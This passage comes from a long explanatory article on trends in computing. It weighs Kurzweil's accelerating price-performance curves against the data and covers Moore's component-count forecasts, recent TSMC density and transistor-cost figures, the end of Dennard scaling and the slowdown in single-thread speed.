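- **Hyperbolic:** ln y = a − c·ln(T − t). The doubling time is 0.693·(T − t)/c, so it shrinks by the same number of days every year and reaches zero in year T, when performance would become infinite.

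The curves can look alike within the data and still diverge quickly afterwards. Suppose that all three have a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000, and that the two smooth ones had a doubling time of 2.2 years in 1950:

| Curve | Doubling time in 2000 | In 2023 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One break in the 1940s | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Double exponential | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.65 years |
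| Hyperbolic | 1.2 years | 0.74 years | 0.2 years |

The hyperbolic curve in this example becomes infinite in 2060. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before its end date. Kurzweil rejected such curves in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Nagy and colleagues estimated end dates for their six series, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

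The plain exponential was rejected in all six series. The curves were scored with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The one-break curve scored better than the hyperbolic one in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic in four, but all the differences were too small to choose among these alternatives.

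The way Nagy and colleagues chose the break date also weakens the evidence for a break. To avoid human bias, they let the fitting procedure choose the date, and then tested whether the break improved the fit. Searching for a date calls for a higher statistical threshold than testing a fixed one. But their case against constant growth does not depend on this test, because the hyperbolic fit also rejected constant growth. They expected the one-break curve to forecast badly, since a trend that has changed once may change again.

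Theory also does not help to choose between a single break and a continuous acceleration. Nagy and colleagues showed how a hyperbolic trend could arise if each innovation needs many components and has to wait for the slowest. But the same argument leads to exponential or slower growth under different assumptions about how long the components take.

### Why the early data cannot decide

Even over a century, a continuous acceleration is hard to distinguish from a single break. On a logarithmic scale, two straight lines that meet in about 1958 stay within a factor of two of Kurzweil's formula from 1900 to 2000, while the formula rises by 14 powers of ten. The price-performance of individual machines from a single decade varies by much more than a factor of two.

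Estimates of the gain in price-performance between 1900 and 1945 differ enormously because there are only a few dozen machines from before 1940, most of them poorly documented, which is too few to average out the scatter. Nordhaus's pre-war rate implies a factor of 1.3, the rate that AI Impacts read from Rieber and Muehlhauser's chart implies about 180, and Kurzweil's formula implies about 25,000. The break of the 1940s is unmistakable if Nordhaus's figure is right, but Kurzweil's would mean there was hardly a break at all.

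Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each author counted. Kurzweil divided a machine's speed by its price, while Nordhaus added running costs, which were mostly the operator's wages. A cheaper adding machine therefore improves Kurzweil's measure much more than Nordhaus's. A smooth curve also spreads any sudden jump over the surrounding years, so the jump to ENIAC looks like steady progress in decades when there may have been little. The machine-by-machine evidence for a jump in the 1940s is stronger evidence of a break than any of these curve fits.

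### Growth since the 1940s in several datasets

The datasets agree more closely after 1940. AI Impacts compared four of them in 2015, including Koh and Magee's series, which Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) extended to 2014 for *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. The table shows how long each measure of performance per dollar took to grow tenfold.

| Dataset | Measure | Long-run average | Latest period estimated |
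|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | standard operations | 5 years | 4 years (1980s and 1990s) |
| Koh and Magee, extended | instructions (MIPS) | 5 years | 4 years (2000–2014) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | instructions (MIPS) | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | 7.7 years | no estimate |
| Wikipedia's price list | FLOP/s | 4 years | 3 years (since 1997) |

AI Impacts gave little weight to the Wikipedia list, which had only two entries from before 1990 and few usable citations. It settled on about 5 years for instructions per dollar and 7.7 years for FLOP/s per dollar.

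One reason for the gap is that floating-point speed rose more slowly than instruction speed. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* cites a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated across many computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

By this formula, FLOP/s rises only 7.8-fold when MIPS rises tenfold. That would lengthen Sandberg and Bostrom's 5.6 years for MIPS to 6.3, about a third of the way to their 7.7 years for FLOP/s. Chance could explain much of the rest, because their 95 percent confidence interval for FLOP/s runs from 6.5 to 9.2 years.

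In every dataset with two estimates, recent growth was faster than the long-run average. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single acceleration in the mid-1980s. The datasets are also not independent, because Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec, as did Koh and Magee.

### Doubling times after 2005

More recent data are a better test, because they are plentiful and Kurzweil published his formula before they existed. The formula implied that the doubling time would fall from 1.1 years in 2005 to 0.9 in 2023, and that price-performance would rise about 220,000-fold over that period.

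Kurzweil's later figures fall well short of this. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every 16 months. In 2001 he had written that it doubled every year, and in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he put the doubling time at less than a year.

The chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book starts in 1939, and he describes the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. In the Science Friday interview *Ray Kurzweil The Singularity Is Nearer Book*, he gave the chart's endpoints as 0.000007 and 135 billion calculations per second per constant dollar. The average doubling time between them is about 19 months, only slightly longer than the 16-month doubling time since 2005.

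According to a note to the chart, the trend goes back at least to the 1880s. But at the same rate, computing per dollar would have grown about three billionfold between 1890 and 1939, and no estimate of pre-war progress comes near that. If there was a single break, the line should be straight from about 1940 and much flatter before then.

Defenders of the long-run trend reply that ordinary processors are the wrong hardware to measure after 2005. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has extended Kurzweil's chart, argues in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) that Nvidia's GPUs overtook Intel's processors in price-performance about 15 years earlier, and that custom chips for neural networks are now taking the lead. Nothing Intel had made in those 15 years matched the best price-performance available. GPUs suit neural networks because they do many small calculations in parallel.

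The reply is correct about where the cheapest computation was, and it explains how fast growth could continue after single processors slowed down. But it doesn't support the claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Jurvetson's chart shows a gain of 21 powers of ten in 128 years, an average doubling time of 1.8 years. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), he wrote that a general capability such as computation tends to follow "a pure exponential" across successive technologies, a weaker claim than the one Kurzweil made in 2001.

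Moving from processors to AI chips also changes what counts as a calculation. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Nvidia's H100 at 65 trillion operations per second per $1,000 with 16-bit numbers and 129 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A commenter pointed out that such figures come from specialized matrix units, and that the $30,603 chip's general-purpose units perform at most 67 trillion operations per second in total, about a sixtieth of its 8-bit rate. The choice of which operations to count matters less for the cheapest hardware. A $270 AMD gaming card in the same post performs about 79 billion single-precision operations per second per dollar, more than half of Kurzweil's 135 billion. Using the card instead would lengthen his doubling time since 2005 only from 16 months to 17.

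The post defends the accelerating curve. It argues that the doubling times of two to three years in recent studies reflect a single technology on the flattening part of its S-curve, and that a new technology could return growth to the long-run path. The author fitted the curve by eye, put the current doubling time at 0.93 years, and projected a gain of roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold on an ordinary exponential. The 1,000-fold figure is too high even for the accelerating curve, since a doubling time of 0.93 years gives about 185-fold in seven years and Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold.

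This defence is hard to refute, because any slowdown can count as the end of one technology just before the next. But the years from 2005 to 2023 already included the kind of technology change that Kurzweil's theory relies on, from ordinary processors to GPUs and AI chips. Even with that change, the gain was about a twentieth of what his formula implied. Epoch AI's rate for AI chips since 2023 is slower still, at a doubling every 1.7 years.

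## Counts of components per chip: Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

For more than half a century, computers have used the last of Kurzweil's five technologies, the integrated circuit, a piece of silicon holding many transistors and other components. The number of components on a chip is easier to establish than a machine's speed or price. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast it in 1965 and again in 1975. The second forecast is unusual because Moore predicted a slowdown, by working out which source of growth was running out.

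### The cheapest number of components

In 1965, many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that chips would be cheaper. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, so each one costs less. But the share of chips that work, called the yield, falls as the circuits become more complex. Beyond some point, the rejected chips cost more than the extra components save. At any date, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore estimated that this number was about 50 in 1965.

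A simple model shows why this number grows. Suppose that every chip costs the same amount C to make, and that the yield falls as e^(−n/N), where n is the number of components. The cost per working component is then

C × e^(n/N) / n

which is lowest when n = N. A chip with twice as many components costs 36 percent more per component, and one with four times as many costs five times as much. Defects are spots on the silicon, so N is the number of components per unit of area divided by the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Cleaner manufacturing and smaller components both raise N, which moves the minimum to more complex chips and lowers the cost there.

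Moore reasoned that the most complex chips on sale would never be far beyond the minimum, because costs climb steeply past it. He plotted a 1959 transistor as one component, added chips made by his employer, Fairchild Semiconductor, and found that the number of components per chip had doubled every year. Sixteen doublings from 1959 gave a forecast of about 65,000 components by 1975. Existing methods could fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so a chip with 65,000 needed only about a quarter of a square inch.

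The forecast was bold because it was based on a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore (1995) later wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he had not expected much precision and mainly wanted to show that integrated circuits had a future.

### A slowdown predicted from its causes

By 1975, the most complex chip on Moore's chart had about 32,000 components. This was half his forecast, but close to the trend line for a thousandfold extrapolation. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into three factors. The table adds the logarithmic growth rate that each factor implies.

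| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Logarithmic rate | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 19% | same pace |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 22% | same pace |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 | 29% | at most a factor of four left |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | 69% | slower |

Manufacturers could make larger chips because they had reduced the number of defects. They had also narrowed the lines that form the circuits from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Halving the width of both the lines and the gaps between them fits four times as many components into the same area. Cleverness was the growth that larger chips and narrower lines did not explain. Engineers had, for example, reduced unused space such as the barriers that isolate one component from the next. Moore calculated this remainder from the trend line's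 figure of 65,000 components. Using the actual chip's 32,000 would have given a factor of about 50.

Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to fewer defects, and he expected lines to shrink to a micrometre or less, which would yield about as large a gain as before. He expected less from cleverness, at most another factor of four. The 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that passes electric charge along a row of closely spaced electrodes. It needed no contacts inside the array, so there was almost no empty space left to remove. At the previous pace, the remaining factor of four would last about five years, and he predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components per chip would double only every two years.

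Moore's own figures imply a slightly faster pace than his forecast of a doubling every two years. Larger chips and finer lines together increased the component count 640-fold (20 × 32) in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore arrived at two years by treating cleverness as half of all progress, when it was closer to 40 percent. He later explained that he had not thought the data good enough to insist on the difference.

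The Computer History Museum gives another reason for the revision, that Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Moore's 1975 speech does not support this. He based the slower rate on the limit to gains from clever design, and the chip that convinced him was a memory chip.

### Growth after 1975

When Moore reviewed his 1975 forecast in 1995, he found that growth had slowed immediately instead of after the five years he had predicted. He had added the delay because Intel was about to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was working on one with sixteen times. Then engineers discovered that stray particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to these particles, and the new memories never reached the market.

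Starting from 32,000 components in 1975, Moore's actual forecast leads to about 190 million by 1995. Doubling every 1.7 years from the start, as he said he should have predicted, gives about 100 million, and doubling every two years gives 33 million. The largest memory chip expected in 1995 held 64 million bits, with roughly one transistor per bit. That is a doubling every 1.8 years, close to the 1.7 years he had calculated before rounding.

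The forecast succeeded because the other two factors continued. Line widths stayed almost exactly on their earlier trend for 35 years, and chip area grew only slightly more slowly than before. Moore's method let him identify a source of growth that was nearly exhausted, but he had to assume that the others would continue, and his knowledge of Intel's unreleased products made the forecast worse.

### The origin of "18 months"

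Neither forecast contains the popular doubling time of 18 months. In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore credited it to his Intel colleague David House and said that he had never said 18 months. House expected computer performance to double every 18 months because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster. Fortune (2023) gives the same origin in its obituary of Moore. In logarithmic terms, House added about 12 percentage points a year for speed to the 35 percent a year for transistor numbers.

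The 18-month figure has some basis in counts of components. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote that component counts had doubled about every two years on logic chips since the early 1970s but about every 18 months on memory chips, mainly because memory's repeated cells are simpler to design. Moore told an interviewer, in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, that components had doubled every 18 months "for a while", though he had not forecast that rate.

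### Components, speed and price

Component counts measure neither speed nor price. In his 1965 paper, Moore forecast component counts and costs separately. He expected that by 1970 the chip with the lowest cost per component would have 20 times as many components as in 1965, and that each component would cost a tenth as much.

The three factors of 1975 explain much of the gap. A larger chip holds more components but also uses more silicon. Finer lines and cleverness fit more components into the same area, so they reduce the cost of each one. Together they increased density 32 × 100, or 3,200-fold, and Moore reported that the cost per function had fallen "several thousand-fold". That is a fall of about 50 percent a year, while components per chip grew 69 percent a year. Cost per component fell in line with density because manufacturers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon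 roughly constant for decades. Mack attributes this to higher yields, larger wafers (the round slices of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips) and faster equipment.

Without further gains from cleverness after 1975, finer lines alone would have reduced the cost of a component by about 22 percent a year. This is almost exactly Nordhaus's figure for the annual fall in the cost of computing between 1975 and 1985, the decade of slowest decline since the war. The match makes it look as though Moore predicted the slowdown that Nordhaus later measured.

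Slower growth in components per chip may have contributed to the slow decade, but the matching dates are poor evidence that it did. Lines on chips kept shrinking at the same pace until 1995, yet the cost of computing began falling faster after 1985, by 74 percent a year. Among IBM's mainframes, progress had already slowed in the second half of the 1960s, when components per chip were still doubling every year. The 1975 date also depends partly on where Nordhaus placed his knots.

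### Moore's warning about factory costs

By 1995, Moore was at least as worried about rising costs as about physical limits. When Intel began in 1968, a typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost $12,000, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines handled no more wafers per hour than the old ones, although each wafer had 16 times the area. Equipment cost per unit of silicon had therefore risen about 60-fold. A factory that processed 5,000 wafers a week already cost over $2 billion, and he expected construction of the first $3 billion factory to start by 1998.

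Growing sales had paid for all this, but sales could not keep growing so fast for long. The chip industry's revenue was about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986. If the existing trend continued, that share would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and 100 percent by mid-century. Moore concluded that what the industry could afford would increasingly determine how fast the technology advanced.

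Factory costs have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. Under this rule of thumb, cited by The Chip Letter, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which would turn $3 billion in 1998 into more than $300 billion today. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $28–30 billion for the newest manufacturing processes, up from $16 billion for the process introduced in 2020. A factory with the weekly output of Moore's example would therefore cost about $12–13 billion, roughly four times his figure before adjusting for inflation, and its wafers would have more than twice the area of those in his example.

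Even so, few companies can still afford to make the most advanced chips. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. It estimates that a current lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, costs about $220 million and that the next model costs about $380 million.

### Transistor density since 2018

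Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 28 or 5 nanometres (nm), but the names no longer describe any real dimension. On a 5 nm chip, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nm apart. A better measure of progress is how many more transistors fit into the same area. The table uses production dates and densities from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for logic, the circuits that calculate rather than store data. The 5 nm gain comes from Frumusanu (2020), *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology*, and the A14 gain from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

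| Generation | Volume production | Gain in logic density | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3.0 times (over 16 nm) | about 2.5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 1.8 times | 2.4 years |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 1.6 times | 2.9 years |
| 2 nm | late 2025 | 1.2 times | 11 years |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | 1.23 times | 10 years |

New generations arrived every two years until 2022 and now arrive about every three, with smaller gains in density. The smaller gains account for much more of the slowdown than the longer interval does, because a 1.6-fold gain every three years would still double density in 4.4 years. Logic density grew at a logarithmic rate of 26 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, and it should grow at 6 or 7 percent a year between 2022 and 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new generation now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high-volume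 production, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026).

TSMC also sells improved versions between the main generations, but they add little density. TSMC (2026) announced that A13, due in 2029, will take up 6 percent less area than A14, and that a late version of the 2 nm process will raise logic density by 2 or 3 percent. A16, a version for AI chips that supplies power from the back of the wafer, is due to enter volume production in 2027 and should increase density by 7 to 10 percent.

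Whole chips gain less density than their logic, because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. When TSMC first described its 3 nm process, it promised 1.7 times the density for logic but only 1.2 times for memory and 1.1 times for analog circuits. Frumusanu calculated that a chip with 70 percent memory and 30 percent logic would shrink by about 26 percent at most, giving 1.36 times the density. For its 2 nm process, TSMC states 1.15 times the density for a typical mixture of circuits.

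The number of transistors in a finished product can still grow quickly, because manufacturers now join several chips in one package. TSMC currently makes packages with 5.5 times as much silicon as a lithography machine can expose at once. It plans to reach 14 times in 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. Moore suggested in 1965 that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged circuits might be cheaper. But like the larger chips of his 1975 analysis, these packages gain transistors by using more silicon, which the buyer has to pay for.

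### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Some engineers believe that transistors stopped getting cheaper more than a decade ago. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Zvi Or-Bach, head of a chip design company, concluded in 2014 that this happened at the 28 nm generation, which TSMC introduced in 2011. Milind Shah of Google supported this conclusion with a chart in which the cost of 100 million logic gates stays flat or rises slightly after 28 nm. He presented the chart at a conference in 2023, according to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*.

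PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objects that retail prices are evidence against this claim. Intel's top desktop processors of about 2013 had a little over two billion transistors and cost $600 to $999. The Core i9-14900K has about 25 billion and costs about $550. Retail prices also cover design, marketing and profit, so they can hide a large rise in manufacturing cost, but the twelvefold rise implied by a constant cost per transistor would be hard to hide. However, Shah's figures seem to describe mainly what TSMC charges, while Intel made its processors in its own factories, so both claims may be roughly true, but of different manufacturers.

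Mack's figures also contradict a complete stop at 28 nm. He wrote that in the decade before 2015, the cost of finished silicon per unit of area rose about 10 percent a year while the area of a transistor shrank about 25 percent a year. A transistor therefore became about 17 percent cheaper each year. But Mack warned that 2015 might be the year when the cost per transistor began to rise.

For later generations, dividing the rise in the price of a wafer by the gain in density gives the change in cost per transistor. In estimates compiled by Live in the Future, a transistor became 27 percent cheaper in the 3 nm generation, because density rose by a factor of 1.7 and the price of a wafer by a factor of only about 1.25. On Frumusanu's memory-heavy chip, where density rose by a factor of only 1.36, the same rise in wafer price would make a transistor about 8 percent cheaper. The price of a wafer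 leaves out the fixed cost of designing a product for a new process. SemiAnalysis pointed out that this cost has grown so much that a company must sell more and more chips before the newest process lowers its cost per transistor.

The cost per transistor appears to rise in the 2 nm generation. Live in the Future puts the price of a wafer at $20,000 for 3 nm and $30,000 for 2 nm, and Simon-Kucher also projects about $30,000 for 2 nm. At those prices, a 2 nm wafer costs 50 percent more for 1.2 times the density, so each logic transistor costs 25 percent more. Bajarin estimates the cost of a billion transistors at about $5.40 in the 5 nm generation and about $11 in A16, using a model that allows for the many defective chips among very large AI processors. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than of its exact level, and describes it as almost flat in the generations just before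 2 nm.

All of these figures are estimates, since TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. They also reflect market power as well as manufacturing cost. Wang's *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips has given TSMC and Samsung more leverage over prices. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports an expected rise for a process in production since 2022, and Sohail's *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (2026) reports a further increase that includes much older processes. If the 3 nm price rose by 15 percent and the 2 nm price stayed the same, a 2 nm transistor would cost about 9 percent more than a 3 nm one, down from 25 percent, although neither would have become cheaper.

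Competition could instead lower the cost per transistor. The Japanese manufacturer Rapidus plans to sell 2 nm wafers for around $20,000 in 2027 (Shilov 2026, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*). If it matched TSMC's density and yield, its transistors would cost about 17 percent less than those on a $20,000 3 nm wafer.

There is strong evidence that the cost of a transistor has fallen much more slowly since the 28 nm generation than before it, but weaker evidence that it stopped falling then. At current prices, it will probably rise at 2 nm. Even if wafer prices stopped rising, TSMC's planned gains in logic density would add only 6 or 7 percentage points a year to price-performance, compared with the total gain of 40 percent a year, in logarithmic terms, for AI chips since 2023.

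## The end of Dennard scaling and the slowdown in single-thread speed

For decades, shrinking transistors made them faster and, in principle, cut their power use enough that a chip packed with more of them ran no hotter. Those gains largely ended in the mid-2000s, although the number of components per chip kept growing. Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs a single sequence of instructions, had been improving by 52 percent a year in the fastest processors. After 2015 it improved by only 3.5 percent a year.

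### Dennard's scaling rule

The transistors in modern chips are switches in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, calculated what happens when engineers shrink such a transistor by a factor k in every dimension and lower its voltages by the same factor:

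1. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and electrons move at the same speed. The transistor is k times narrower, so the current falls by k.
2. Capacitance, the charge that the gate holds per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
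3. The switching delay is the charge to be moved divided by the current, or capacitance × voltage / current. It falls by k, so the chip's clock can run k times as fast.
4. Power per transistor is voltage × current, which falls by k².
5. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so power per unit of area stays constant.

Dennard's team at IBM tested the rule with k = 5 by building one transistor with a 5-micrometre channel and another with a 1-micrometre channel. After the team divided the larger transistor's current and voltage values by five, the two transistors' current-voltage curves were nearly identical.

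Since the mid-1980s, processors have used a type of circuit called CMOS, which draws power mainly when transistors switch. The power a chip uses is then

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where frequency is the number of switches per second. In a typical generation of chips k was about 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The table works through one such generation, first under Dennard's rule and then with the voltage held fixed. Each figure is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

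| Quantity | Dennard's rule | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Under Dennard's rule, a chip gets twice as many transistors, runs 40 percent faster and gives off the same heat. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, called this "almost too good to be true". Actual speeds rose less, because wires did not speed up with the transistors. A wire that is thinner and shorter by a factor of k has k times the resistance, which cancels the fall in its capacitance, so a signal takes as long to cross it as before.

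### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. At room temperature, this leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.06 to 0.1 volts that engineers take off the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. Shrinking the transistor does not change this relationship, which depends on temperature. Dennard and colleagues noted the problem in 1974 but worried about it mainly for memory chips.

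Their 1-micrometre transistor had a threshold of about 0.4 volts. One more generation of shrinking would lower that to 0.29 volts and multiply the leakage by 14 to 80. By the 2000s, leakage was a substantial part of a chip's power use, and Borkar and Chien wrote that engineers could not lower the threshold any further. The supply voltage had to stop falling too, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

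Chipmakers had never followed the rule exactly. They kept supply voltages at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s to suit the rest of the computer. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, estimates that the voltage fell by about 15 percent per generation instead of the 30 percent the rule requires. By the formula above, power per unit of area then rises 1.4-fold per generation, or roughly 30-fold in two decades. The actual power consumption of microprocessors rose about 100-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, while their area changed little.

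Faster clocks probably explain most of the remaining factor of three. Designers divided the work on each instruction into more, shorter steps, which let clock rates rise faster than transistor speeds did. The National Research Council considers this the main source of the power problem, but González's figures suggest the voltage mattered more.

This growth could go on for a while because early chips used little power. The move to CMOS had also cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of more than 30. Hennessy and Patterson's *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2012), the opening chapter of a standard textbook on computer design, reports that the Intel 80386 of 1985 used about 2 watts and a 3.3 GHz Core i7 of 2010 used 130 watts. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts of heat from a chip.

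Experts give different dates for the end of Dennard scaling. A later edition of the textbook puts it around 2004. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) describes a marked slowdown in 2007 and almost no scaling left by 2012, while the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey dates the end to about 2000. These dates are compatible if scaling faded gradually and its loss became a serious constraint only when chips reached the cooling limit.

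### The clock plateau and the move to several cores

The end of Dennard scaling abruptly slowed the growth of clock speeds. The VAX 11-780 of 1978 ran at 5 MHz and an Intel Xeon of 2003 at 3,200 MHz, but a Xeon of 2010 ran at only 3,330 MHz. If clock speeds had kept rising by 40 percent a year, as they had from 1986 to 2003, they would have reached about 34,000 MHz by 2010.

In 2004, Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors and joined other manufacturers in putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. One reason was that slowing a core cuts its power use by a larger percentage than its speed. In an example from Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, a chip's voltage and clock rate both fall by 15 percent, and its power falls to 0.85³, or 61 percent, of the original. By the same formula, two cores at 79 percent of full voltage and speed use as much power as one core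 at full voltage and speed, and together they do 59 percent more work.

Another reason was that large cores use transistors inefficiently. Under Pollack's rule, an observation about past Intel designs, a core's speed grows only with the square root of its number of transistors. Borkar and Chien used the rule to compare ways of using the 150 million logic transistors they expected a chip to have in 2018. In the table, a core of 25 million transistors, typical of 2008, has a speed of 1.

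| Design | Speed on one task | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One core of 150 million transistors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Six cores of 25 million | 1 | 6 |
| Thirty cores of 5 million | 0.45 | 13 |

The design with the highest throughput is therefore the slowest on any one task.

Adding cores does not remove the power limit, however. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, power per unit of area still rises 1.4-fold each generation. A chip already at the cooling limit could keep only 71 percent of its transistors active after one generation, and 26 percent after four. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, gives the example of a 24-core Intel server chip with a limit of 165 watts. A single core can run at 3.4 GHz, but all 24 at that speed would draw 255 watts, so the chip runs at 2.2 GHz when every core is active.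 The 255-watt estimate is probably too low, since it assumes that a faster clock needs no extra voltage.

Designers have reduced the problem by giving more of the chip to cache. Cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data, and it needs much less power than logic. Borkar and Chien calculated that a typical desktop chip of about 2008 could hold 75 million logic transistors and no cache, but would use almost 90 watts. Within a limit of 65 watts, it could hold 50 million logic transistors and 6 megabytes of cache, which matches Intel's Core 2 Duo.

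### Measured speeds since 1978

The best-known record of single-thread speed is a chart that Hennessy and Patterson update with each edition of their textbook. It shows the speed of each year's fastest microprocessors relative to the VAX 11-780, measured with SPEC's integer tests, programs that work mostly with whole numbers. The table gives the ordinary growth rates from the 2019 edition of *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, adds logarithmic ones, and lists the main causes that Hennessy and Patterson name.

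| Period | Ordinary yearly growth | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 20% | 3.5 years | better chip technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 42% | 1.7 years | new processor designs as well |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 21% | 3.3 years | end of Dennard scaling |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 11% | 6.1 years | limits to the use of more cores |
| After 2015 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 20 years | end of Moore's law as well |

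The doubling times here are calculated from the growth rates. The textbook rounds some of its doubling times loosely, giving two years for growth of 52 percent and eight years for 12 percent. The 2012 edition put growth before 1986 at 25 percent instead of 22. Both editions also mention growth of 35 percent a year, which Hennessy and Patterson attribute to chip technology alone after microprocessors arrived in the late 1970s. This rate is not a separate period on the chart.

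Over the whole record, the fastest processors became about 50,000 times faster, including a gain of more than 1,200-fold in the 17 years from 1986 to 2003. If that period's growth of 52 percent a year had continued, processors in 2017 would have been about 40 times faster than they were.

SPEC has replaced its test programs several times, which makes a series this long hard to build. Of the 82 programs in the six suites from 1989 to 2017, only six appeared in three or more suites. Hennessy and Patterson therefore use a scaling factor to convert scores from one suite to the next. An error in the factor would create a false jump between suites but would not affect growth within one. SPEC's newest suite, from 2026, has no official conversion factor. The hardware site ServeTheHome ran it and the 2017 suite on three systems, and the new integer scores were 55 to 58 percent of the old ones, so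 the choice of system would change the conversion by about 5 percent. That difference would have been negligible when speeds grew 52 percent a year, but at 3.5 percent a year it equals a year and a half of progress.

The rates after 2003 are also imperfect measures of single-thread speed. Since 2007, the fastest results have come from compilers that automatically spread parts of a program over several cores, usually four, so the growth of 23 percent partly reflects the extra cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports two lower estimates but treats both as too low. Bill Dally of Nvidia put the yearly gain at closer to 5 percent, and a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that single-thread speed had begun to fall. Growth clearly slowed, but how much it slowed in those years is uncertain.

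These figures also measure speed rather than price-performance, because the chart uses the fastest processors regardless of price. Growth in single-thread speed slowed in about 2003, but Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing did not start to fall more slowly until the mid-2010s.

### What caused the acceleration of 1986

Hennessy and Patterson attribute the acceleration largely to RISC (reduced instruction set computer) processors, whose early versions they led at Stanford and Berkeley. Computers such as the VAX had many complicated instructions, each of which took several clock cycles. RISC processors had only simple ones. The effect on speed follows from a formula:

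time per program = instructions per program × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle

Engineers at Digital, which made the VAX, later compared the two approaches. The complicated design needed about 75 percent as many instructions as a RISC processor made with similar technology, but each instruction took five to six times as many cycles. The RISC processor was therefore about four times as fast.

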